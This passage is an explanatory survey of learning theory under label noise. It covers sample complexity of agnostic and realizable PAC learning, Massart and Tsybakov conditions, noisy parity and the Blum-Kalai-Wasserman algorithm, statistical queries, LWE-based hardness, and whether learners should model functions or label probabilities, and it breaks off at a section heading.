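When a class has d = 10, the learner can face ten such coins at once, one for each input in a shattered set. It has to learn about each coin from that coin's own tosses, which is why d multiplies the number of examples. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, calculated the exact lower limit on the excess risk that a learner can guarantee in the agnostic case. The algorithms that reach this limit are voting procedures, much like taking the majority of the tosses.

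The coin also explains when learning is fast. Suppose two rules disagree on a share D of cases and their risks differ by ε. Only the disagreements help to compare them, and the better rule is right in a share ½ + ε/(2D) of these. The learner needs about (D/ε)² disagreements to detect this bias, and therefore about

D/ε² examples.

In the realizable case, the perfect rule and a rule with risk ε disagree only where the latter errs, so D = ε and the learner needs about 1/ε examples. The number rises to about 1/ε² if the two rules disagree on a large share of cases but have almost the same risk. This calculation compares only two rules, but multiplying by d gives roughly the right number for a whole class.

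### Between the two extremes

With noisy labels, the number of examples a learner needs can grow in proportion to 1/ε, as it does without noise, where ε is the error rate measured against the correct labels. Suppose the class contains the target function and noise flips each label with probability q. A rule with error rate ε disagrees with the target function on a share ε of examples, and on those the recorded label matches the target function with probability 1 − q. The learner needs about 1/(1 − 2q)² such examples to tell which of the two is correct, and therefore about 1/(ε(1 − 2q)²) examples in total.

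| Share of labels flipped | Examples needed, relative to correct labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 45% | 100 times |
| 49% | 2,500 times |

Even with 45% of labels flipped, halving ε only doubles the number of examples.

*Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) describes a more general condition that Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec introduced. The condition is that the class contains the Bayes predictor and |2p(x) − 1| is at least some h > 0 at every input, so no label is close to a fair coin toss. Any learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors then has an excess risk of about d/(nh), up to a logarithmic factor. Random flips are the case h = 1 − 2q. The excess risk is measured on the recorded labels, and dividing it by 1 − 2q gives the error rate on the correct labels, which is why 1 − 2q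 is squared in the formula above.

Alexandre Tsybakov's condition allows inputs whose labels are split nearly 50:50, as long as they are rare. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy use a more general version, in which a rule with excess risk ε may disagree with the best rule on at most Bε^β of cases, for some constant B and some β between 0 and 1. Substituting this bound for D gives B/ε^(2−β) examples. The exponent 2−β is 1 when β = 1, as under Massart's condition, and 2 when β = 0, where the condition imposes no real restriction.

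For an intermediate case, suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and p(x) = x. The best threshold is 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 classifies 10% of cases differently, but the labels there are nearly coin tosses, so its excess risk is only 1 percentage point. In general, a threshold that disagrees with the best one on a share D of cases has an excess risk of D², so β = ½ and the learner needs about 1/ε^1.5 examples. For ε = 0.01, that is 1,000 examples, compared with 100 in the realizable case and 10,000 in the worst case.

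A low best risk also speeds up learning. When two rules disagree about a yes-or-no label, exactly one of them is wrong, so D is at most the sum of their risks. If the best rule has risk τ and its competitor τ + ε, then D is at most 2τ + ε. Hanneke and colleagues describe the corresponding lower bound for whole classes, which is about

d(τ/ε² + 1/ε) examples.

For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, this gives 16,000 examples if the best rule errs in 15% of cases, but only 2,000 if it errs in 1%.

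Picking the rule with the fewest training errors (empirical risk minimisation) does not quite achieve this. Hanneke and colleagues proved that every proper learner can need about ln(1/τ) times as many examples. They also constructed an improper learner that avoids the extra factor unless τ is very small. It searches for two nearly best rules that disagree relatively often. Where they agree, the best rule's error rate is lower than it is overall, so learning is easier. The algorithm fits a separate rule to the cases where they disagree, which are still rare.

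Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy found that a learner can avoid slow learning if it may decline to answer. Declining incurs a loss of ½ − g, slightly less than the expected loss of guessing with a fair coin. Their algorithm collects rules that do almost as well as the best one on the training data, and declines some cases where two of these rules disagree. Including the loss from declining, its risk exceeds that of the best rule in the class by about d/(ng), up to a logarithmic factor, for any distribution. With d = 10, coming within 0.01 of the best rule's risk takes about 10,000 examples if the loss for declining is 0.4, instead of 100,000 if it is 0.5. So agnostic learning is slow because the learner must choose an answer even where the sample gives hardly any reason to prefer one.

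### Using a learner that cannot handle noise

Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, showed directly why agnostic learning is possible whenever realizable learning is. Their procedure turns any algorithm for the realizable case into an agnostic learner:

1. Draw a sample of inputs without labels, and a separate sample with labels.
2. List every way in which some rule in the class could label the first sample. Run the realizable algorithm on each of these labelings, and keep all the resulting rules as candidates.
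3. Output the candidate with the fewest errors on the second sample.

One of the labelings in the second step is the one the best rule in the class would produce. Given that labeling, the realizable algorithm very probably finds a rule that almost always agrees with the best one. The learner does not know which labeling this is, but the third step finds a candidate that is about as good. The realizable algorithm never receives a noisy label, because the procedure uses the real labels only to compare candidates.

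For example, suppose c is unrecorded and the class contains the rules "always 1", "a", "b" and "a and b". These rules label a large enough unlabelled sample in four different ways, so each labelling corresponds to one rule. The rules' error rates are 60%, 25%, 25% and 15%, so a moderate number of noisy labels is enough to pick out "a and b".

The comparison is reliable only if the procedure has few enough candidates. A threshold rule can label 100 distinct numbers in only 101 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible ways. For a class with VC dimension d, the number of labelings grows roughly like the sample size to the power d. The number of examples needed to compare candidates grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so the procedure needs about d/ε² examples in total, up to a logarithmic factor. Trying every labeling can take far too long in practice, but it doesn't require more data.

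The equivalence can fail when labels are numbers, because, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, a label can encode the whole rule in its digits. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a class contains one rule for every function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each input. Let the rule's label at x be h(x) plus a small number, 0.0h(1)h(2)h(3)…, whose digits list all the values of h. A single exact label then reveals the entire rule. Rounding the labels to whole numbers removes these digits. The learner then has to learn an arbitrary yes-or-no function on infinitely many inputs, and no finite number of examples is enough for that.

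In this case, a tiny error makes a learnable problem unlearnable. Hopkins and colleagues proved that such codes are essentially the only obstacle. Under mild conditions on the loss function, a class is agnostically learnable if and only if it remains learnable after a suitable rounding of its labels.

### Slow learning without noise

Two rules can disagree often and have almost equal risks even when a target function exists. Suppose a class contains only "always 1" and "always 0", and the target function assigns 1 to 51% of a huge number of equally common inputs, in no recognisable pattern. Nearly every example then has a new input, and its label is as hard to predict as the toss of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. Finding the better rule therefore takes as many examples as it would if such a coin decided the labels.

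Ben-David and Urner (2014), in *The sample complexity of agnostic learning under deterministic labels*, studied problems of this kind, in which every input has exactly one label but the target function may lie outside the class. They argue that the setting is realistic because modern datasets record enough features to almost determine the label. They found that the VC dimension no longer determines how many examples a learner needs. For every d, some classes of VC dimension d need only about d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, while others need about d/ε².

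The difference depends on the diameter of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its rules disagree. The class of blocklists with at most ten accounts has a VC dimension of 10 and a diameter of 20, since two ten-account lists with no account in common differ on 20 accounts. Threshold rules on a continuous scale have a VC dimension of 1, but their diameter is infinite because infinitely many numbers lie between any two thresholds.

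A class with a finite diameter K can be learned by memorisation. *Refining the Sample Complexity of Comparative Learning* (Rahmanian Ashkezari, 2025) gives a version of Ben-David and Urner's proof. The learner stores the label of every input in its sample and labels all others with an arbitrary fixed rule from the class. At most K/ε inputs can have a probability of ε/K or more, and a sample of about (K/ε) log(K/ε) cases very probably contains all of them. The learner makes no mistakes on stored inputs. Among the other inputs, its fixed rule differs from the best rule on at most K, each with a probability below ε/K, so these add less than ε to its risk.

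This argument would fail with noisy labels, because a stored label could be wrong. For example, if all cases share one record, the class of "always 1" and "always 0" has a diameter of 1. One example is enough when the label is deterministic, but the 51% coin still takes thousands of examples.

When the diameter is infinite, the target function's labels can look like coin flips. The class contains pairs of rules that disagree on arbitrarily many inputs. If examples are drawn from enough of these inputs, the sample almost never contains the same one twice, and memorisation is useless. Ben-David and Urner proved that every learner needs at least about 1/ε² examples for such a class. They raised this bound to d/ε² for classes that can label each of d large groups of inputs all 0 or all 1, independently of the other groups, because each group then acts as a separate coin.

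They also found classes that an improper learner can learn from about d/ε examples, but for which every proper learner, including any that minimises training errors, needs about d/ε². Rahmanian Ashkezari illustrates this with two inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. The class again contains only "always 0" and "always 1". One input makes up 51% of cases and the other 49%. A proper learner has to work out which input is more common, and that takes thousands of examples even if it already knows both labels. An improper learner can store the two labels and make no mistakes.

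The table compares the number of examples needed in different situations, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Labels | Target function or Bayes predictor | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | In the class | d/ε |
| Flipped at rate q | In the class | d/(ε(1 − 2q)²), for error on correct labels |
| Deterministic | May be outside, finite diameter K | at most K/ε |
| Deterministic | May be outside, infinite diameter | at least 1/ε² |
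| Any | May be outside | d/ε² in the worst case |

Noise is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for slow learning. According to Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy, slow rates have at least two separate causes: labels that are close to 50:50 given the features, and a Bayes predictor outside the class. Recording enough features to determine the label removes the first cause, but it may not speed up learning if the resulting target function is too complicated for the class. Many common classes, including thresholds and rectangles on continuous scales, have an infinite diameter, so deterministic labels alone do not improve their worst-case rate of 1/ε².

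Even when the diameter is finite, the bound K/ε can be too large to be useful. With K = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, it is 100 million examples. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, reduced the dependence on K to its cube root. For fixed δ and up to logarithmic factors, their learner needs about K^(1/3) d^(2/3)/ε examples, and for some classes no learner can do better. Their learner picks the rule with the fewest training errors, but returns the stored label for any input in the sample.

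To see where the cube root comes from, suppose two rules disagree on K = 1,000,000 equally common inputs, and m of the n examples in the sample are among these. The learner is likely to pick the worse rule only if the better one's advantage on these inputs is at most about 1/√m. It has also memorised the correct labels for a fraction of about m/K of them. Both quantities are 1% at m = 10,000, so for larger m, memorisation roughly makes up for a wrong choice. For smaller m, the possible loss is at most about √m/n, which reaches K^(1/3)/n at m = K^(2/3) = 10,000.

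For d = 1 and K = 1,000,000, the new bound is 10,000 examples at ε = 0.01, the same as 1/ε². At ε = 0.001, the new bound is 100,000, while 1/ε² is a million. Deterministic labels therefore help such a class only when ε is below about 0.01. For classes with an infinite diameter, Ben-David and colleagues bounded the number of examples from above and below using two variants of the VC dimension. Whether these two variants can ever differ is an open question.

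### Learning curves for a fixed distribution

All these guarantees cover the worst distribution for each sample size. The worst coin might have a bias of several percentage points with 100 examples, and about half a point with 10,000. A real learner faces a single distribution, whose bias stays fixed as the sample grows. Once the sample is large enough to reveal that bias, the error falls exponentially. With the 51% coin, the chance of a wrong majority falls from 2.3% after 10,000 tosses to 0.003% after 40,000.

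Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, worked out how fast the excess risk over the best rule in the class can fall for a fixed distribution. They extended a 2021 theory by Bousquet, Hanneke and others that covers the realizable case. In both theories, the constants in the rate may depend on the distribution.

| Hypothesis class | Realizable case | Agnostic case |
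|---|---|---|
| Finite | exponential | exponential |
| Infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | exponential | near-exponential |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | faster than n^(−1/2) |
| Infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

A Littlestone tree has an input at each node and two branches below it, one for the label 0 and one for the label 1. A class shatters the tree if, for every finite path down from the top, some rule in the class gives all the labels on that path. Thresholds on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on can't shatter an infinite tree. If the first input is 10 and its label is 1, only ten thresholds remain possible, so the tree can continue for only a few more levels below that branch. Thresholds on the real numbers can shatter an infinite tree, because another threshold always lies between any two.

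Each node of a VCL tree contains a set of inputs, one at the first level, two at the second and so on, and has a branch for every possible labeling of those inputs. A class with a finite VC dimension never has an infinite VCL tree.

For infinite classes, the same trees mark the boundaries with and without noise, and noise changes only the speeds. A finite class always has a gap between the risk of its best rules and that of the next best, such as the 10 points between "a and b" and its nearest competitors in the three-condition example, and this gap makes the rate exponential. An infinite class can contain rules whose risks come arbitrarily close to the best, which can make the rate slightly slower than exponential.

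The largest change is in the third row of the table, which includes thresholds on the real numbers. "Faster than n^(−1/2)" means the excess risk multiplied by √n tends to zero for every distribution, but no specific faster rate holds for all of them. In the earlier example with p(x) = x, the excess risk falls like n^(−2/3). If p(x) is flatter where it crosses one half, the exponent is closer to −1/2. For instance, when |2p(x) − 1| grows like the ninth power of the distance from the best threshold, the rate is about n^(−0.53).

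A class can also be learnable in this sense without being PAC learnable. One example divides the whole numbers into blocks of size 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each rule in the class assigns any labels within a single block and 0 everywhere else. The class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite and no sample size works for all distributions. But a single correct label of 1 identifies the block and leaves finitely many rules, so the class has no infinite Littlestone tree. For any fixed distribution, its excess risk falls at a near-exponential rate even with noisy labels.

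The class of all yes-or-no functions on the whole numbers has an infinite VCL tree. Some algorithms still approach the best possible risk for every distribution, noisy or not. But for any algorithm and any rate chosen in advance, some distribution makes the algorithm learn more slowly than that rate, even if every label is correct.

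## When does noise make learning computationally hard?

A sample can contain enough information to identify a good rule even when there is no practical way to compute that rule. Learning theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, for example with the square or cube of the number of features. Noise can turn a problem with a simple, efficient algorithm into one with no known efficient algorithm. The standard example is parity, where the label is the sum, modulo 2, of an unknown subset of n features, each 0 or 1.

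### Parity with clean labels

Addition modulo 2 follows the usual rules except that 1 + 1 = 0. If we add two inputs this way, feature by feature, the label of the resulting input is the sum of their labels modulo 2. A learner can therefore work out the labels of inputs it has never seen.

Suppose there are three features and the label is x₁ + x₃. The learner is given the examples A, B and C, but not this formula.

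| Examples added | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 1 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 1 1 | 0 |
| B + C | 1 0 0 | 1 |
| A + B + C | 0 1 0 | 0 |
| A + C | 0 0 1 | 1 |

Each of the last three inputs contains a single 1, so its label shows whether that feature belongs to the subset. The first and third features do, and the second does not. This procedure is Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving linear equations. With n features, it needs n examples, none of which is a sum of others. If the inputs are uniformly random, a learner has to draw fewer than two extra examples on average to get these. The calculation takes about n³ steps.

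### One unrecorded bit

Suppose the label is x₁ + x₃ + z, where z is an unrecorded bit that is independent of the recorded features and equals 1 with probability 0.3. When z is 0, the label is x₁ + x₃, and when z is 1, it is the opposite. Averaging over z gives label 1 a probability of 0.3 where x₁ + x₃ = 0 and 0.7 where x₁ + x₃ = 1. Flipping each label of x₁ + x₃ at random with probability 0.3 would produce data with exactly the same distribution. The best rule on the recorded features is still x₁ + x₃, and it errs in 30% of cases.

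Elimination no longer finds this rule reliably. If z happens to be 1 only in example C, C has label 1 instead of 0. The last three labels in the table then become 0, 1 and 0, and the learner concludes that the label is x₂. This one wrong label reverses the answer for every feature because C appears in all three sums.

The sum of two labels is right if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, give the general formula. If each label is wrong with probability q, the sum of s labels is right with probability

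½ + ½(1 − 2q)ˢ.

With q = 0.3, each additional label in a sum multiplies the advantage over a coin toss by 0.4. For 60 features, elimination typically adds together about 30 examples to isolate one feature, which leaves an advantage of less than one in a trillion. Getting a reliable answer by majority vote would take nearly 10²⁴ repetitions of the calculation, each on fresh examples.

With uniformly random inputs, the right subset agrees with about 70% of the recorded labels and every other subset with about half, so 2,500 examples are enough to tell them apart. But 60 features have about 10¹⁸ subsets. A computer that tested a billion subsets per second would need 36 years to test them all, and each further feature would double the time. The learner also cannot approach the right subset gradually, because a subset that is wrong about one feature fits the labels no better than one that is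 wrong about thirty.

### Shorter sums

Errors build up as a sum includes more examples, so Blum and colleagues look for short sums. Their algorithm draws far more examples than elimination needs, so that many of them agree on a large block of features.

1. Divide the n features into a blocks of b features each, and draw about a · 2ᵇ examples.
2. Group the examples by their values in the last block. In each group, pick one example at random, add it to all the others and then discard it. The last block of every remaining input now contains only 0s.
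3. Repeat this for the other blocks until only the first block can contain a 1. Every remaining input is now a sum of 2ᵃ⁻¹ of the original examples.
4. Find the input 1, 0, …, 0, which turns up about 63% of the time. Its label is one vote on whether the first feature belongs to the subset.
5. Collect more votes from fresh examples and take the majority. Then do the same for the other features.

The grouping does not use the labels, so the errors within a sum remain independent and the formula above still applies. The table shows the approximate resources needed to determine the role of one feature out of 60 when 30% of labels are wrong, leaving out constant factors.

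| Blocks | Examples in each sum | Examples per vote | Votes | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 billion | 40 | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | 4 | 3 million | 1,500 | 5 × 10⁹ |
| 4 | 8 | 130,000 | 2 million | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 5 | 16 | 20,000 | 5 × 10¹² | 10¹⁷ |

Larger blocks need more examples per vote, but smaller blocks make the sums longer and the votes less reliable. Three blocks are best here, and the five billion examples they need are manageable. With 120 features, the best choice needs about a million times as many. In general, Blum and colleagues use about ½ log₂ n blocks, so each sum contains only about ½√n examples. The running time and the number of examples are then both 2^O(n/log n), where O(n/log n) means at most a constant times n/log n. This grows more slowly than 2ⁿ but still much faster than any polynomial.

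Much shorter sums exist among that many examples, but nobody knows how to find them quickly. Blum and colleagues point out that efficiently finding a sum within a constant factor of the shortest length would reduce the time to 2^O(√n).

A later algorithm by Vadim Lyubashevsky starts from only n^(1+γ) examples, for any small constant γ > 0, and adds together random groups of them to create the many examples the block method needs. These artificial examples are noisier, and the running time rises to 2^O(n/log log n). According to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026), the two algorithms were still the state of the art in September 2026, more than 20 years after their publication.

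Kothari and colleagues solved a related problem in about the same time. Given inputs with purely random labels, their algorithm produces a proof that no parity rule fits noticeably more than half of the labels. They also showed that sum-of-squares methods, a powerful general family of optimisation algorithms, need roughly 2^Ω(n) time for a slightly sparser version of this problem, where Ω(n) means at least a constant times n. The failure of these methods is therefore not good evidence that a problem needs exponential time.

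Nobody has proved that noisy parity is hard, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Some encryption schemes depend on the assumption that it is hard. Another hardness assumption failed in October 2026, when OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that the logical problem 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2^O(n log log n/√log n). This is slower than the block method's 2^O(n/log n), so the new bound does not by itself speed up the learning of noisy parity.

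### Learning from averages

Many other problems stay easy when labels are noisy. Kearns found a general reason in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*. In the statistical query model, the learner never sees individual examples. It asks how often a property, such as "a holds and the label is 1", holds among correctly labelled cases, and receives an answer accurate to within a tolerance. The number of questions and the precision of the answers must both stay polynomial.

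Kearns proved that any class efficiently learnable in this way is also efficiently learnable when labels are flipped at random, at any rate below one half. The reason is that random flips distort averages in a known way. If the flip rate is q, then

recorded frequency of "a and label 1" = (1 − 2q) × true frequency + q × frequency of a.

In the three-condition example with all three conditions on record, condition a holds in 50% of cases, and in 32.5% of cases a holds and the label is 1. If a clerk flips q = 30% of labels, the second figure is recorded as 0.4 × 32.5% + 0.3 × 50% = 28%. A learner that knows q can solve this equation for the true frequency. The correction multiplies sampling errors by 1/(1 − 2q), so the learner needs more examples. If q is unknown, the learner can try a range of values, fit a rule for each, and keep the rule that agrees best with the recorded labels.

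The theorem covers nearly every class known to be efficiently learnable, though some algorithms need changes. For example, a learner can fit a rectangle in the plane of colour and softness by drawing the smallest one that contains all the tasty papayas in the sample. A single hard, green papaya wrongly labelled tasty could make this rectangle much too large. Kearns instead divides each axis into short intervals and estimates the share of tasty papayas in each. He places the rectangle's edges where this share rises noticeably above zero. One wrong label hardly changes these estimates.

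The flip rate can change over time, for example when a faulty machine produces a burst of wrong labels. Kearns showed that this is no harder than a constant rate if the average rate stays below one half and the errors are unrelated to the inputs, because a learner can shuffle the examples to spread the errors evenly.

### Why averages reveal nothing about parity

Parity is the exception. With uniformly random inputs, the answer to any question about averages is almost the same whichever subset is the right one. Each input contributes a fraction 1/2ⁿ to the average. If we choose the subset at random, any input other than all 0s is equally likely to have label 0 or 1, and the labels of two different inputs are independent of each other. The variance of the average is therefore the sum of the variances of 2ⁿ contributions, each at most ¼ · (1/2ⁿ)². The total is at most

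2ⁿ · ¼ · (1/2ⁿ)² = 1/2ⁿ⁺².

Suppose there are 60 features and the answers are accurate to within 0.001. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity is far from its mean, a single answer can rule out at most about two in ten trillion subsets. After a million questions, the learner may have ruled out only two in ten million. Any two of the remaining subsets give different predictions on half of all inputs.

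This result requires no unproven assumption. It also explains why elimination is so fragile. Elimination has to use exact relations between individual examples, and wrong labels destroy those relations.

Blum and colleagues showed that their block method can learn some parity rules from noisy labels in polynomial time, even though no efficient learner can do so from statistical queries, which provide only averages over examples. These rules involve only the first log n · log log n features, roughly. They also proved that any class that can be learned slightly better than guessing from averages over small groups of examples, up to about log n at a time, can also be learned slightly better than guessing from ordinary averages.

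### Three kinds of noise for linear threshold rules

A linear threshold rule multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. For example, a bank could approve a loan when the applicant's income minus twice their debt is high enough. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) notes that, without noise, an efficient algorithm can learn such a rule for any distribution of the features. Each example gives one linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy them all. A few wrong labels can leave the inequalities with no solution.

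If the labels are flipped at random, a learner can still find the correct weights from averages. Kearns gives a simple method for rules with threshold zero and features whose distribution is the same in every direction. The error rate of a candidate rule is then the angle between its weights and the correct ones, divided by π. Estimating this angle for candidate rules whose weights point in n independent directions determines the correct weights. More general algorithms, also based on averages, remove the restriction on the distribution.

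Massart noise, which is noise that meets Massart's condition, can have a different flip rate in each case, up to a limit η below one half. The correction for averages then no longer works unless the learner knows where the errors fall. Suppose the clerk in the three-condition example flips 30% of labels when a holds and none otherwise, so the overall rate is 15%. The recorded frequency of "a and label 1" is again 28%, but correcting it with the overall rate gives 29.3% instead of 32.5%.

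Robert Sloan asked in 1988 whether an efficient algorithm could handle such noise even for simple "or" rules, and the question stayed open for three decades. Until shortly before 2020, nobody knew how to guarantee an error rate of even 49% for threshold rules with at most 1% of labels flipped, according to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020). *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm that works for every distribution of the features. It guarantees an error rate of at most η + ε.

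This guarantee can be far above the Bayes risk. If the clerk flips 30% of labels in a difficult 5% of cases and none elsewhere, the best rule errs in 1.5% of cases, but the guaranteed bound is just over 30%. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness* shows that learners using only averages over the data cannot improve much on η in general. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) gives polynomial-time algorithms that do much better when the features have a well-behaved distribution.

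Arbitrary noise, the agnostic case, is harder still.

| Label noise | What an efficient learner can achieve |
|---|---|
| None | Error close to zero, for any feature distribution |
| Random, same rate everywhere | Error close to the best possible, for any feature distribution |
| Massart, rate at most η | Error η + ε for any feature distribution; close to the best possible for some structured ones |
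| Arbitrary | Coming within ε of the best rule appears to be hard, even for normally distributed features |

Evidence that the problems in the last two rows are hard for all learners, not only those that use averages, comes from learning with errors (LWE), a problem like noisy parity but with a modulus larger than 2. Each LWE label is a weighted sum of the input's numbers, with secret weights, taken modulo that larger number, plus a small random error. The assumption is that no fast algorithm can tell these labels from random numbers. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, lists earlier proofs that learning threshold rules is hard under strong versions of this assumption, both with Massart noise and with arbitrary noise on normally distributed features. For arbitrary noise, "hard" means that no algorithm runs in time polynomial in both the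 number of features and 1/ε.

Recent discoveries in cryptography have not overturned these results. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found a much faster quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems without that structure, and no better attack by ordinary computers on either kind. The hardness results for threshold rules use LWE without the extra structure.

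### Deterministic but unpredictable

A problem can also be hard to learn when every label is correct and the features fully determine the label. A pseudorandom function is a rule with a secret key, for example a string of 128 bits. Anyone who knows the key can quickly compute the label of any input, but no efficient procedure can distinguish the labels from coin tosses without the key.

So no efficient learner can predict the labels noticeably better than chance. If one could, we could tell the pseudorandom function from coin tosses by training the learner on some of the labels and testing it on new inputs. It would do better than chance on the function's labels, but it would be right only half the time on coin tosses.

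The key is the same for every case, so it is not a hidden variable in the earlier sense. The recorded input determines the label, and the Bayes risk is therefore zero. The sample also contains enough information to learn from, because a rule that fits 10,000 random examples and comes from one of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys almost certainly errs in less than 1% of cases. But the learner has no efficient way to find a key that fits among more than 10³⁸ candidates.

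Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. A flaw in one cryptographic system therefore does not refute the argument. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not in the standards designed to resist quantum computers.

Much simpler rules can also be hard to learn. In November 2026, Vardi studied noiseless learning of juntas, rules that depend on only a few of the recorded features. If no algorithm solves LWE in dimension m in time 2^o(m), where o(m) grows more slowly than m, then no polynomial-time algorithm can learn juntas on N features once the number of relevant features grows faster than log log N · log log log N. This holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing and may output any kind of rule.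 The same is true of decision trees of comparable size. The theorem requires the learner to succeed for every distribution of the inputs, so learning may still be easy for a particular distribution.

The obvious method is to try every possible set of relevant features and check whether cases that agree on them always have the same label. With ten relevant features out of 1,000, each check is quick, but there are about 3 × 10²³ sets. For log N relevant features, this method takes N^O(log N) steps. Vardi proved that, under the same assumption, no algorithm can reduce the exponent by much more than a factor of (log log N)².

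## Should a learner look for a function or for a probability distribution?

This question combines two separate choices: what to assume about how the labels arise, and whether to output an answer or a probability for each case. A learner can assume that labels are partly random and still output a yes-or-no rule, such as "a and b" in the three-condition example with c unrecorded.

### Three assumptions about the labels

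The narrowest assumption is a function plus uniform noise, where every recorded label is wrong with the same probability. A p-concept is more flexible, though the learner usually assumes that its probabilities follow some known pattern. In agnostic learning, the learner assumes nothing about the labels.

In the example, uniform noise is the wrong assumption because the errors of "a and b" all fall on the mixed records, where only one of a and b holds. The p-concept with values 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 1 is exactly right. The agnostic approach cannot be wrong, but it gives the learner no pattern to exploit.

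Looking for a function makes the most sense when hypotheses must be simple, when someone needs a direct decision, or when the features nearly determine the label. For the concept "tall", the best yes-or-no rule only needs the height above which more than half of people would use the word, so estimating the exact share at every other height wastes data. If Ben-David and Urner are right that modern datasets record enough to almost determine the label, there is often little noise to model.

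The case for learning probabilities is that noise often has a structure that a learner can use, even if no input occurs twice. Kearns and Schapire show this for curves like the one for "tall". Their algorithm sorts the examples by height, divides them into groups of equal size, and uses the share of 1s in each group to estimate the probability of a 1 in that range of heights. The true probability never falls as height increases, and it stays between 0 and 1, so it can rise by more than 0.05 within at most 20 of the groups. In the other groups it is nearly constant, so the share of 1s is a good estimate. With enough groups, those 20 contain only a small fraction of cases.

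Modelling the noise can help a learner find a function. Ronald Rivest had asked whether an efficient algorithm could learn decision lists, in which the first test that applies gives the label, from randomly flipped labels. Kearns and Schapire pointed out that a list whose labels are flipped at rate q is a p-concept, in which the probability of label 1 is q wherever the list gives 0 and 1 − q wherever it gives 1. Their algorithm for probabilistic lists can learn these probabilities, and rounding them to 0 or 1 gives a good approximation to the original list.

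### Counting bits

We can compare the assumptions on the same data by code length. Suppose two people both have the values of a and b for 1,000 cases, and one wants to send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. In an efficient code, a label to which the model gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a better model makes the message shorter.

In a typical sample of 1,000 cases, "a and b" is wrong in 150. Under uniform noise, each correct prediction takes log₂(1/0.85) = 0.23 bits and each exception takes log₂(1/0.15) = 2.74 bits, for a total of about 610 bits. Sending a list of the 150 exceptions' positions takes roughly the same number, about 605 bits.

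With the p-concept, the labels take no bits in the 500 cases where a and b agree, because they are certain. In the other 500, each of the 350 labels of 0 takes log₂(1/0.7) = 0.51 bits and each of the 150 labels of 1 takes log₂(1/0.3) = 1.74 bits, for a total of about 441 bits.

| Model of the labels | Bits for 1,000 labels |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 40% of labels are 1 | 971 |
| "a and b", wrong in 15% of cases | 610 |
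| Probabilities 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 1 | 441 |

The last two models lead to the same predictions and the same 150 mistakes. The 169-bit difference between them is the gain from knowing where the mistakes can occur.

The message must also describe the model. Naming one of the sixteen rules takes 4 bits, and stating an error rate or a probability precisely enough for 1,000 cases takes about 5 bits. The rule and its error rate therefore take about 9 bits and the four probabilities about 20, so the p-concept still gives a shorter total message by a wide margin.

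The probability model would be a worse hypothesis than the rule "a and b" if the records also contained ten irrelevant yes-or-no features and the model listed a separate probability for each of the 4,096 possible records. That list would take about 20,000 bits, far more than the labels. The rule would need only about 6 more bits, to say which two of the twelve features it uses. A p-concept can be shortened in the same way, by naming the two relevant features and giving four probabilities. Kearns and Schapire proved that p-concepts with a small, fixed number of relevant features are efficiently learnable. With k relevant features, however, the model needs 2ᵏ probabilities, so for k = 10 even this shorter description takes about 5,000 bits. A short rule is then the better hypothesis for 1,000 cases unless the probabilities follow a simpler pattern.

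The p-concept also loses its advantage if the noise is uniform. When a clerk flips 15% of the labels of "a and b" at random, both models need 610 bits for the labels, so the p-concept's extra probabilities are wasted. If the features nearly determine the label, modelling the noise gains little, whether or not the noise is uniform. A rule that errs in 1% of cases needs about 81 bits for its exceptions, and no model of the noise could save more than that. If someone records c, the majority rule has no exceptions, and naming it among the 256 rules on three features takes 8 bits. One extra measurement therefore shortens the message much more than any model of the noise.

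### When the uniform-noise assumption keeps a learner wrong

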